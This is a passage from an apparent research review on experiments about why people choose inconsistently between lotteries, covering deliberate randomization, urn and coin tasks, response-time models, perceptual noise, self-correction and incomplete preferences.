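A perturbed utility model allows people to mix over dominated bets. It also predicts that people choosing between a bet and a sure $15 will take the bet more often as its chance of winning rises. Six probabilities give fifteen pairs of questions to compare. Of the people who mixed, only 18 percent fit the prediction in all fifteen pairs, but the average person failed in fewer than three, mostly between neighboring probabilities such as 75 and 80 percent. Agranov and colleagues consider the fit reasonably good but the explanation unsatisfying, since the model just assumes that people like variety.

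Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in which the same people who like to randomize over gains dislike randomizing over losses. Neither a general liking for variety nor noise that works the same way for gains and losses would produce that difference.

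## Experiments on whether chosen mixtures explain inconsistency

People often choose a mixture when an experimenter offers one, and they often answer the same question differently when it is repeated. If deliberate randomization explains the varied answers, someone who asks for a 70/30 mixture of A and B should also pick A about 70 percent of the time when choosing repeatedly between them. Feldman and Rehbeck found a modest correlation between the two behaviors, but much of it came from people who never mixed in either task. Experiments by Adeney and by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examine the link more closely.

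### Four choices and an urn

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 103 students in Zurich make 168 choices between two lotteries. Thirty-seven pairs of lotteries came up four times each, in random order among 20 other pairs used to estimate each student's risk aversion. The instructions did not mention the repeats. Afterwards the students saw the 37 pairs once more and picked one of five urns for each pair. An urn held four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, so depending on the urn, the student had a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of getting a particular lottery. A student could have produced any of these mixtures across the four earlier choices for that pair.

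Each of 103 students faced 37 pairs, giving 3,811 cases. Students varied their answers in 19 percent of these cases and chose a mixed urn in 25 percent. Students who mixed more also varied their answers more, with a correlation of 0.775 across students. Across pairs, the correlation was 0.974.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think these correlations have a common cause. When two lotteries are nearly equal in utility, people choose less consistently and are also more willing to leave the choice to a draw from an urn. The estimated utility gaps did predict both behaviors, but only loosely in individual cases, alone accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in inconsistency and 4 percent of the variation in mixing.

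Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then took the 945 cases in which a student chose a mixed urn and checked whether her four earlier answers had the same proportions as the urn. The two matched in only 144 cases, or 15.24 percent, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis that people vary their answers to carry out the mixture they want.

### How often a deliberate mixer would match

That comparison is too strict, because a perfect deliberate mixer would also produce more mismatches than matches. She could not plan three answers of A and one of B for a question that she did not expect to see again. She would have to randomize afresh each time, and luck would often give her the wrong proportions. If she wants A with probability 0.75, the chance of exactly three A's in four answers is 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25, or 42.2 percent. If she wants an even mixture, the chance of two A's is 6 × 0.5⁴, or 37.5 percent.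 Students chose a 25 or 75 percent urn in 608 cases and the even urn in 337, so the expected rate of matches is

(608 × 0.422 + 337 × 0.375) / 945 ≈ 40.5 percent.

The same method shows how often someone who deliberately mixes would, by chance, give the same answer all four times. The table's first column gives the urn's chance of delivering the lottery with the higher expected value.

| Urn chosen | Cases | Answers matched the urn | Expected from independent draws | Same answer all four times | Expected from independent draws |
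|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 136 | 16.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 337 | 13.4% | 37.5% | 53.7% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 472 | 16.1% | 42.2% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| All mixed urns | 945 | 15.2% | 40.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |

The conclusion still holds under the fairer benchmark, but in a weaker form. The 945 cases come from only 84 students, so they are not independent, but a gap of 25 points is still far too large to be due to chance. Some of the students may have been following their chosen mixtures. If none of the other students ever matched by accident, those who were mixing could account for at most 15.2/40.5, or 38 percent, of the 945 cases, and so for a little over a third of all the inconsistent answers in the experiment.

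Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also scored each case from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for complete consistency, and found that repeated answers were more consistent on average (0.440) than urn choices (0.416). But chance would produce most of this gap, because four random draws are on average more consistent than the odds behind them. Someone who wants an even mixture, for example, gets an uneven split 62.5 percent of the time. If every student had drawn her answers at the odds of her urn, the average score for those answers would have been 0.437.

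The total amount of inconsistency is about what chosen mixtures would produce. Independent draws at the odds students chose would have given varied answers in about 708 cases, and students varied in 716. But in 352 of those 716 cases, the student later chose an urn that held only one lottery, so judging by that choice, she did not want a mixture. Errors or changing tastes must explain most of these 352 cases.

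The limited choice of urns cannot explain the mismatch. A student who wanted A 87 percent of the time might have chosen the 75 percent urn because it was the nearest. But even she would have given the same answer all four times in only about 57 percent of cases, while students who chose that urn gave the same answer all four times in 72 percent.

Timing may explain some of it, because the urns always came last. In 55 cases a student picked one lottery all four times and then chose an urn filled entirely with the other. She may have changed her mind or misread the urns. Giving half the students the urns first would have helped show how much such changes matter.

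The results also count against the idea that people choose a mixture because they are close to indifferent. Students who picked the even urn had given the same answer all four times in 54 percent of cases, the rate expected of people who pick one of the lotteries 86 percent of the time. Many of them had a clear favorite and still wanted an even chance of the other lottery when offered it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that these students may have a taste for mixing that affects their choices only when the possibility is obvious.

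### Halved prizes and priced coins

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether being close to indifference causes people to mix. They showed 225 online participants the same 37 pairs of lotteries twice, once unchanged and once with a 50 percent tax on every prize. Each time, participants could pick a lottery or leave the choice to a free coin flip. If the utility of a sum x is x^α, the tax multiplies the utility gap between the two lotteries by (1/2)^α, which brings participants closer to indifference.

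Participants used the coin in 4.66 percent of the untaxed questions and 5.48 percent of the taxed ones. The increase is statistically significant but small, and at least half the participants never used the coin in either kind of question. Some coin flips were probably careless, since people also flipped in about 3 percent of questions where one lottery dominated the other.

People may have flipped the coin more often because comparing the lotteries seemed less worthwhile with half as much money at stake, so the higher rate does not show that closeness was the cause. The pattern across pairs also suggests this explanation. Coin use doubled from 4.2 to 8.7 percent for the two "easy" pairs taken from Agranov and Ortoleva, where the lotteries are far apart, but rose only from 4.7 to 6.2 percent for the four "hard" pairs. If closeness drove coin use, participants should have flipped more often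 for the hard pairs, with or without the tax.

In their last experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 221 online participants seven pairs eight times each, four times without a coin and four times with one that cost nothing, 10, 30 or 50 pence. People took the free coin 11.9 percent of the time and the priced coins 5.9, 3.8 and 3.8 percent of the time, an average of 4.5 percent. Of the 221 participants, 165 never took a priced coin.

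The newer result is close to Agranov and Ortoleva's. In the newer experiment, 56 people, or 25 percent, paid for a coin at least once in 21 opportunities, compared with 29 percent in ten opportunities in the older one. The taste for randomizing looks much weaker in the newer experiment when its share of opportunities is compared with the older experiment's share of people. Reluctance to pay is also weak evidence about the wish to mix, since people can randomize for free in their heads.

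Participants varied their answers in 32 percent of cases when there was no coin, but those who varied more did not use the coin noticeably more. The correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.775 for the urns. This counts against the claim that varied answers express a wish to mix. It does not support the common-cause explanation either, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had predicted that the two behaviors would be correlated and that coin use would depend on how close the options were in utility. The estimated utility gap did not significantly predict coin use. With only seven pairs and so few coin flips, though, the experiment had little chance of detecting either relationship.

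Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also asked participants about their answers. About 90 percent had noticed that questions were repeated, and 84 percent of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described a change of mind and 10 described hedging. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, by contrast, most people who varied their answers to a question repeated in a row said they had done so on purpose. But some participants in the newer experiment may have said they tried to be consistent because it seemed the more respectable answer.

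### Offering people their own mixture

In the first round of the basic version of Adeney's experiment, online participants saw twelve pairs of lotteries with expected values of about $12 or $14. They moved a slider in steps of 10 percent to set the odds of getting each lottery, and the screen showed the resulting mixture as a single lottery over money. In the second round, each question paired a mixture from the first round with one of its two component lotteries, and participants again used a slider to set the odds. The experiment had 900 participants across three versions, one of which replaced the slider with ten choices on one screen.

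Someone who prefers her 70/30 mixture to any other should put all the weight on it when the second round pairs it with A. Adeney counted 90 percent or more as a match. Someone who prefers A but chooses noisily should put more than half the weight on A.

About half of the first-round slider answers mixed lotteries, and the rest put all the weight on one. Among the mixtures that reappeared in the second round, 75.7 percent fit noisy preferences, 14.8 percent fit a preference for mixtures and 20.2 percent fit neither. These figures add to more than 100 because some answers fit both.

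The 75.7 percent is only 7.2 points above the 68.5 percent that Adeney calculated would fit noisy preference if people set the second slider at random. The rule is lenient because it counts every 50/50 mixture as a fit, whatever the person does next, and such mixtures make up 30.6 of the 75.7 points. When neither answer was a 50/50 mixture, people leaned the same way in both rounds about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In the version with ten choices, they did so 65 percent of the time.

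If the noise is equally strong in every question, noisy preference predicts more specifically that the second answer should still favor A but be closer to 50/50 than the first. Only 34 percent of the mixtures in the basic version fit this prediction, compared with 25 percent for random answers.

The standard for counting someone as preferring mixtures was stricter, since a person who set the slider at 80 percent instead of 90 no longer qualified. But the 14.8 percent is also below the 18.2 percent that random answers would produce, so strict scoring does not fully explain the low figure.

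Some participants may not have recognized their own mixture. In a third version, Adeney told them that one lottery in every second-round question would be a preferred lottery that they had specified earlier or that had been chosen for them. The share whose choices fit a liking for mixtures rose to 23.7 percent, which is above chance. It is hard to tell whether the notice helped people find what they wanted or nudged them to repeat themselves. Participants may also have avoided some mixtures because they looked complicated. Mixtures have more possible payoffs than the lotteries they come from, and participants put about 3 percentage points less weight on a lottery for each extra payoff.

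#### What the slider measures

Adeney treats the slider position as a record of how often a person would pick each lottery, but a noisy chooser has no obvious reason to build a mixture. Someone who follows random expected utility would put all the weight on whichever lottery she preferred at that moment. Additive noise could lead her to a mixture if each slider position had its own random term, though that is an odd account of how people use a slider. Half of the answers were mixtures, which counts against the simplest noise models regardless of the second-round results.

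The design also tests for only one kind of preference for mixtures, the kind Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, in which a person picks the mixture because it is the best lottery available. Someone whose utility includes the entropy term from the perturbed utility model instead likes variety in the act of choosing. She would pick 70/30 in the first round and put 56 percent on A in the second, as the softmax rule implies, so Adeney would classify her as a noisy chooser.

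Participants used the option to skip, meant for people who could not compare the lotteries, in 8 to 13 percent of first-round questions, depending on the version. Adeney dropped 224 of the 900 participants, most for failing a comprehension question, but 24 of those dropped had skipped every question in one of the rounds. These 24 were the most likely to have been unable to choose, so the skipping rate is probably an underestimate. Adeney preregistered the experiment, but the January 2026 version is a working paper. The study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues has passed review at *Management Science*.

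### The other side

Agranov and Ortoleva do not seem to have replied in print to these experiments. They may not have to change their view much, since their own overview treats the wish to randomize as a further cause of inconsistency alongside error and changing preferences. The urn experiment refutes the claim that inconsistent answers generally carry out a chosen mixture, but some of them still might.

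*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) uses new data to argue that people randomize deliberately, but does not discuss the urn experiment. In the study, 109 students in Rome chose between the lotteries in each of ten pairs four times, with other questions in between, and then three times in a row. When the questions were spread out, students varied their answers in 34 percent of easy cases and 38 percent of hard ones, not counting pairs in which one lottery dominated the other. The rates fell to 20 and 27 percent when the questions came in a row. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to lapses of attention and the remaining variation to deliberate randomization. However, part of the drop occurs because three answers give fewer chances to vary than four. If every student picked one option 89 percent of the time, answers would vary in 37 percent of cases with four answers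 and 29 percent with three.

The rest of their case depends on assuming that noise does not change between identical questions asked in a row, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues dispute. They never offered the students a mixture, so their data cannot show whether the students who varied their answers wanted one.

Manghi and colleagues also found that students were less consistent when the lotteries' attractions conflicted, for instance when one lottery had the better chance of the top prize but the lower expected value. When students changed their first answer, they tended to switch to the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. Manghi and colleagues interpret this as an occasional deliberate attempt to win that prize. But if most first answers favored the safer lottery, most switches would be to the other one, whatever the reason.

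Conflict between options can also make choices inconsistent without deliberate randomization. In He and Natenzon's moderate utility model, which is a noise model, people choose less consistently when the options differ more. In two of their regressions, Manghi and colleagues found that students varied their choices significantly more when the expected values were closer, although they conclude that closeness in expected value does not matter once dominated lotteries are excluded.

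## Response times, noisy perception and corrected choices

Besides recording what people choose, researchers studying inconsistent choice have timed people's answers, tracked their hands as they moved toward an option, and shown them their own inconsistent answers to see whether they would change them.

### Adding up evidence

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, a person comparing gambles A and B keeps a mental tally that starts at zero. Thinking of A's top prize pushes the tally up, and noticing A's chance of paying nothing pushes it down. On average the tally drifts toward the better option, and it drifts faster when the utility gap is larger, but it also fluctuates at random. She picks A if the tally reaches an upper bound first and B if it reaches a lower bound first.

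Let the bounds be +a and −a, let the drift be d per second, and let the random part have a standard deviation of 1 over one second. Then

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2ad)],

which is the softmax rule again. Her average decision time is a × (2P(A) − 1)/d, or a² if the options are equally good. The table uses a = 2 and a drift of one quarter of the utility gap, which makes β equal to 1. The times leave out reading the options and clicking.

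| Utility gap | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.85 | 70% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1.69 | 84% | 3.3 seconds |
| 2.94 | 95% | 2.4 seconds |
| 4.60 | 99% | 1.7 seconds |

Close choices are therefore both inconsistent and slow. People spend the most time on choices where a mistake matters least, because it takes longer to find out that two options are about equally good than to notice a clear difference. Christopher Chabris and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how impatient people were from how long they took to choose between money now and money later. The discount rates were nearly the same as those estimated from the choices themselves.

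In this model β depends partly on how careful she is. If she doubles the bounds, she chooses A 84 percent of the time instead of 70, but takes 13 seconds on average instead of 3.8. Someone with the original bounds and twice the utility gap also chooses A 84 percent of the time, but takes 3.3 seconds on average. Response times can therefore distinguish these two people even though their choice frequencies are the same. Response times still can't show whether a slow drift means that she cares little about the difference or that she is bad at judging it.

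In the model, inconsistent choices are misjudgments caused by noise that is new for every question. In this simple version, people choose the worse option less often than the better one, but both choices take the same time on average because the tally wanders toward either bound in the same way.

### Recovering a preference from response times

To infer a preference from inconsistent choices, researchers normally have to assume something about the noise. The 2018 working paper version of *Time Will Tell*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1/20 chance of 20. Her attitude to risk varies between occasions, and she takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time. The sure payment is never better by more than 0.83 units of utility, but the gamble can be better by as much as 2.31. On average,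 the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05. A researcher who assumed that the noise was symmetric would conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, replace the assumption about noise with data on response times. They assume that a person answers faster when she feels a larger utility gap at that moment, whichever option it favors. If, for every time limit, A is at least as common as B among the answers she gave within that limit, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the distribution of the noise.

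Suppose that two people each answer the same question 100 times and pick A 70 times.

| Answers given within | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 A, 4 B | 6 A, 18 B |
| 4 seconds | 40 A, 13 B | 30 A, 26 B |
| 8 seconds | 62 A, 24 B | 58 A, 29 B |
| Any time | 70 A, 30 B | 70 A, 30 B |

The first person prefers A on average. We can't conclude this about the second, because most of her fastest answers are B. For her, A might be better by 1 unit of utility on 70 occasions and B by 3 units on the other 30, which would make B better by 0.2 on average.

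The proof relies on the link between the speed of a choice and the size of the gap between the options. If A leads B at every deadline, then for any given size, gaps larger than that are at least as common in A's favor as in B's. Adding up these frequencies over all sizes gives the average gap in each direction, so A's average advantage is at least as large as B's.

In the example with the gamble, neither option meets the condition, because the fastest answers all favor the gamble but the sure sum is chosen more often overall. The method therefore gives no answer instead of a wrong one. The condition adds no restriction for researchers who believe in softmax or the drift-diffusion model, since Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that choices generated by either always meet it.

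If the noise is symmetric, response times can also predict unobserved choices. Suppose a person chooses between A and C 100 times and picks A 70 times. With symmetric noise, the gap in value she perceives is larger than the true gap on half of all occasions. Because larger perceived gaps produce faster choices, those 50 occasions are her 50 fastest choices of A, and the response time of the 50th fastest corresponds to the true gap. The same calculation works for B against C. If her 50th fastest choice of A over C took 3 seconds and her 50th fastest choice of B over C took 4 seconds, then A is further above C than B is, and she should prefer A to B.

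Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tried this on two existing sets of repeated lottery choices. They correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of the choices they had set aside, while the best standard estimates, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, reached 60 and 59 percent. These are good results, given that even the best prediction for a person who splits 70/30 is right only 70 percent of the time. But the advantage disappeared when they predicted choice frequencies, which requires the noise to have the same distribution for every pair.

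The method doesn't explain why a person is inconsistent, since it works equally well for misjudgments and temporary changes in taste. It also isn't suited to deliberate randomization, because someone who has already planned her answers can give them quickly even when she values the options almost equally. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants sped up greatly after the first of three identical questions, and under the method this would count as a sudden jump in how strongly they preferred one lottery.

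### Noise in the numbers

The noise in these models scatters a person's answers around her preference. Noise in how she perceives amounts of money can also shift her answers in one direction.

People can tell 10 dots from 20 at a glance but not 110 from 120, because their sense of quantity is less precise for larger numbers. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, assume that people also use this sense when they evaluate lotteries. In their model, a person's impression of an amount is its logarithm plus a random error. She has some idea of which amounts are usual, so she allows for the error by adjusting her impression toward them.

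Suppose the error has a quarter of the variance of the amounts she usually meets, both measured in logarithms. The best adjustment then keeps 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of her impression and fills in the rest from experience. She can take $10 for sure or an even chance of a larger prize. She only wants to make as much money as she can on average, so she should gamble if the prize is more than $20. But a prize twice the sure sum typically seems only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large. It has to be 2.38 times as large, or about $23.80, to seem twice as large. An economist who observed her choices would conclude that she was risk averse.

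If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25, she takes an even chance of $20 over a sure $10 only 31 percent of the time, although the two have the same expected value. With symmetric noise added to their true values instead, she would take the gamble 50 percent of the time. So the error biases her choices as well as making them vary. Asking her the question a hundred times would not remove the bias, because she would still choose the sure $10 most of the time.

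Khaw and his coauthors found that choice frequencies in their experiment depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, as the model predicts. This is only moderate support for the model, because a person with exact perception, a utility of z^0.8 and a suitable amount of random error would choose in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the noise in perception without changing tastes. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin did this in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022) by varying which amounts came up often, since their theory holds that people perceive frequent amounts more precisely. Participants' willingness to take risks changed with the frequencies, which a fixed utility function with a fixed β doesn't predict.

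Imprecise perception can't be the whole explanation. With the same error, she would choose a 50 percent chance of $9 over a 50 percent chance of $10 about 38 percent of the time, but people almost never do this. When two options differ in only one number, people presumably just compare the digits.

Enke and Graeber also study people's awareness of such noise. They call it cognitive uncertainty, meaning that a person is unsure which action is best for her. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, the noise leads people to treat different delays as partly alike. Suppose someone would give up 1 percent of a payment to avoid each month of waiting, but perceives every delay as halfway between its true length and six months. A one-month delay feels like 3.5 months, so she would give up 3.5 percent to avoid it. A twelve-month delay feels like nine, so she would give up 9 percent, or 0.75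 percent a month. She seems very impatient about short delays and patient about long ones, although her underlying impatience is constant.

Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty and also changed it experimentally. They report that it helps explain why people seem so impatient over short periods and why they often choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Economists had usually treated the impatience as part of people's preferences. If Enke and Graeber are right, some of it is a mistake that people make consistently but would want to avoid.

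### Following the mouse

In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded their mouse movements. Each trial began with a click at the bottom of the screen, after which the two lotteries appeared in the top corners. They measured the area between the mouse's path and a straight line to the chosen lottery. A large area means the hand swerved toward the other lottery, which psychologists take as a sign of conflict.

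When the questions were spread out, 84 percent of students varied their answers at least once, and 65 percent did so when the questions came in a row. These figures are close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 90 and 71 percent. But 24 percent, or 12 students, also varied their answers to a question in which one lottery dominated the other, compared with 6 percent in the original study. They did so only when the questions were spread out. The students had to start moving the mouse within half a second of seeing the lotteries or receive a warning, which may have caused some of these errors.

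Response times fell with repetition in both parts of the experiment. The path became less curved only when the questions came in a row, with a sharp drop in curvature after the first answer. When the questions were spread out, the third path was as curved as the first.

Adamo and Coricelli interpret the drop as planning: students thought about the question once, decided how to split their answers, and then carried out the plan. The low curvature of the later answers fits this interpretation, but students could also simply have remembered the lotteries. Planning fits less well with the finding that, among the 37 students who had not varied on dominated questions, paths for questions repeated in a row were more curved when students changed their answer than when they repeated it. Someone carrying out a plan has no obvious reason to hesitate more over the change.

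Adamo and Coricelli also think that most students randomized deliberately when the questions were spread out. Among the same 37 students, paths in that part were no more curved when they changed an answer than when they repeated one. Adamo and Coricelli argue that noise would have made changed answers look more conflicted, so the students must have been balancing their answers across trials. But the simplest drift-diffusion model predicts no such difference. It also predicts that curvature will stay the same if people evaluate the lotteries afresh each time. To balance their answers, students would also have to notice that a question had come up before and remember what they had picked. Adamo and Coricelli did not test whether picking A made a student more likely to pick B the next time, and with so few repetitions they could hardly have done so.

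The 12 students who varied on dominated questions do seem to have been making errors. When the questions were spread out, their paths were more curved and erratic for changed answers. On the seven questions that appeared in both parts, they changed their answers 3.6 times on average when the questions were spread out and 1.1 times when they came in a row. The other students changed theirs about 2.3 times in both parts. Some of the drop is expected, since Adamo and Coricelli singled out these students for their inconsistency in the first part.

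On the hard questions alone, students who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row were not significantly more likely to vary them when the repetitions were spread out. This weakens the argument that both kinds of inconsistency have the same cause. Adamo and Coricelli also fitted two simple models to the choices. One combines expected utility with random errors, and in the other people flip a mental coin when they are nearly indifferent. The model with errors fitted better, though they consider both models too crude to decide between the two explanations.

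### Letting people correct themselves

Showing people their own inconsistent choices is a more direct way to find out whether those choices are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students.

Participants first saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries, including consistency (always making the same choice between the same two lotteries), transitivity and the independence condition of expected utility theory. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries in 33 questions designed to catch people breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions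 could determine their payment.

Eighty-five percent of participants accepted the consistency rule, and 46 percent of those who accepted it then broke it. To check whether people were agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as always switching to the other lottery the second time. Only 5 percent accepted that switching rule. The table shows how people resolved the conflicts.

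| Accepted rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

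The first row is the most relevant to repeated questions, and it suggests that people mostly want to correct their inconsistent answers. Nobody responded by giving up only the rule. If most had wanted a mixture of the two lotteries, more should have left their answers unchanged.

However, someone whose preference had changed would also revise, even if each of her original answers had been right when she gave it. When she sees them side by side, she applies her current preference to both and gives the same answer. An indifferent person would also lose nothing by making her answers match. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify indifference or a preference for randomizing.

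Accepting the consistency rule is even weaker evidence about whether someone randomizes. When the rule counted for payment, the participant made a choice and the rule repeated it. Someone who wanted a 70/30 mixture could therefore randomize in her head the first time, let the rule copy the result, and still receive A with probability 0.7.

People may also revise because a rule on the screen seems to have authority. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some "education" or "preaching". The opposite rules control for this, and in the laboratory people were much less willing to change their choices to fit them. But in a follow-up with 500 online participants, which tested only independence and its opposite, people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule just as often as to fit independence. Revisions toward independence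 are therefore weak evidence that people had made a mistake, at least online. The follow-up did not test revisions of repeated choices, so the 79 percent for consistency might be stronger evidence of mistakes.

Participants in the follow-up also took a test of whether they stop to question an answer that comes easily to mind. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 30 percent. If people changed their choices mainly because they spotted their own errors, the more reflective participants should have done so more often. Participants seem more likely to have been deferring to the rule, although this is only a correlation.

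A later answer does not always correct an earlier one. Kessler and colleagues gave people a minute to reconsider how generous to be to another participant. When giving was cheap, people became more generous as the minute went on. In further tests, the researchers ruled out the possibility that the first answers were random or were poor attempts to carry out a fixed preference, so these people had changed their minds.

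## Experiments on people who cannot rank the options

People who revise their inconsistent answers may be recovering a preference they had all along, or they may just think their answers ought to match. A person who cannot rank two options has no preference to recover. Experimenters looking for such people must distinguish them from people who are indifferent, since neither group will say that one option is better.

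### The small-improvement test

A small improvement to one option settles the choice for an indifferent person, but someone torn between teaching and nursing may remain undecided after such an improvement. Philosophers call it the small-improvement argument to infer from this that the person cannot rank the options.

The argument assumes that whatever is better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. A person who overlooks small differences may break this rule. She might taste no difference between a dry wine and a slightly sweeter one, or between the second and one sweeter still, yet prefer the first to the third. She would fail the test even though she can compare every pair. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the conditions the argument needs to reveal incomplete preferences.

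In 1962 Robert Aumann proposed a model of a person who cannot rank every pair of lotteries. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarize it, she has a set of utility functions, and

A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in the set.

The woman in the earlier example of cautious stochastic choice has two utility functions. Lottery A pays $20 with probability 0.85, and lottery B pays $10 with probability 0.9 and $120 with probability 0.1. If her utility functions disagree about which lottery is better, she cannot rank them.

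| Option | Average utility if she has little use for more than $20 | Average utility if she dreads leaving with almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| B | 14.0 | 41.0 |
| A | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| A with $1 added to every payoff | 17.4 | 35.3 |
| A with $6 added to every payoff | 19.4 | 41.8 |

Adding a dollar to A is not enough to make both functions rank it higher, so she fails the small-improvement test. The bonus has to exceed about $5.38. The cautious model uses the same functions but values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent, which gives her a complete ranking.

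Truman Bewley's model instead gives her one utility function and a range of beliefs. Suppose one gamble pays $11 if tomorrow's word of the day in a dictionary is a verb and $9 if it isn't, while a second pays $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. If she cares only about average winnings, the second gamble is better when the chance of a verb is below about 36 percent. If she thinks the chance is somewhere between 30 and 40 percent, she cannot rank the two gambles.

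### From missing rankings to inconsistent answers

Neither model specifies what she does when an experimenter requires her to choose. In Bewley's original version she keeps the status quo, but most experiments have none. She may choose at random, take the option listed first, or repeat her last answer. She might pick A over B today and B over A plus a dollar tomorrow, and anyone who treated both answers as preferences would conclude that her preferences are cyclical.

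Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed in 2006 that a person who cannot rank some options may choose any option that is not clearly worse than another on the menu. Their rule implies that she can be inconsistent only about pairs that she cannot rank. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule does not imply any particular choice frequencies. If she cannot rank two options, choosing one of them 70% of the time fits the rule, and so does choosing it every time.

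To predict how often a person who cannot rank the options will choose each one, a theorist has to assume something about how she chooses. If she uses one of her utility functions at random each time, her choices follow random expected utility, and nobody could distinguish them from the choices of a person whose tastes change. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) reports that testing the theory of incomplete preferences becomes computationally hard when the researcher cannot choose the menus, as with choices people have already made.

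### Letting people say that they don't know

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they can rank the options, but they then have no reason to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti tried to give them one. They had 639 online participants compare 25 gambles on the dictionary's word of the day with each of two reference gambles, the same two as in the example above. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say that they did not know. An algorithm would learn their tastes from the answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they had not seen. It would ignore every question they had answered with "I don't know", so participants had a reason to say that rather than give an answer that might lead to a worse choice.

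Thirty-nine percent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They seem to have understood how this answer differs from indifference. When a question paired a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and less than 1 percent said they did not know. Participants also tended to express indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different ones.

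Bewley's explanation, that people are unsure of the probabilities, accounts for little of this. Of the participants who were certain how likely a verb was, 36 percent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, the share was 37 percent. People apparently had trouble deciding how much risk they wanted to take, as in Aumann's model.

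The same participants also answered all the questions without the options to express indifference or say "I don't know". They reversed 14 percent of the clear preferences they had stated when those options were available. Admitted indecision is too rare to explain much of this inconsistency. If people choose at random whenever they don't know, two answers to the same question will differ half the time, which would add one or two reversals per hundred comparisons.

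Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many reversals reflect gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. Ninety-five percent of participants reversed at least one clear preference, so by this standard nearly everyone has incomplete preferences. But ordinary errors could also produce this result. Each person stated about 45 clear preferences, so a 6 percent chance of reversing each one would be enough for 94 percent of people to reverse at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti also found more reversals on questions where other participants often said "I don't know". This fits their interpretation, but people would also make more errors on difficult questions.

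The payment scheme has weaknesses too. Participants learned little about the algorithm, so they could not work out whether an honest "I don't know" was in their interest. Nielsen and Rigotti tried two quite different algorithms and got similar answers, which suggests that people were not answering strategically. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) also object in *Difficult Decisions* that someone who wants a mixture of two gambles cannot teach the algorithm to randomize, so she may say "I don't know" although she knows exactly what she wants.

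### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for indecision in people's choices when they could leave the decision to chance. Participants chose which of two urns to draw a ball from, and won €15 if it had their color. Each urn held 100 balls, all of them red or black. Nobody in the room knew the mix in one urn. The mix in the other was known and changed by five balls per row over 21 rows, from 100 red balls to 100 black balls. In each row, participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

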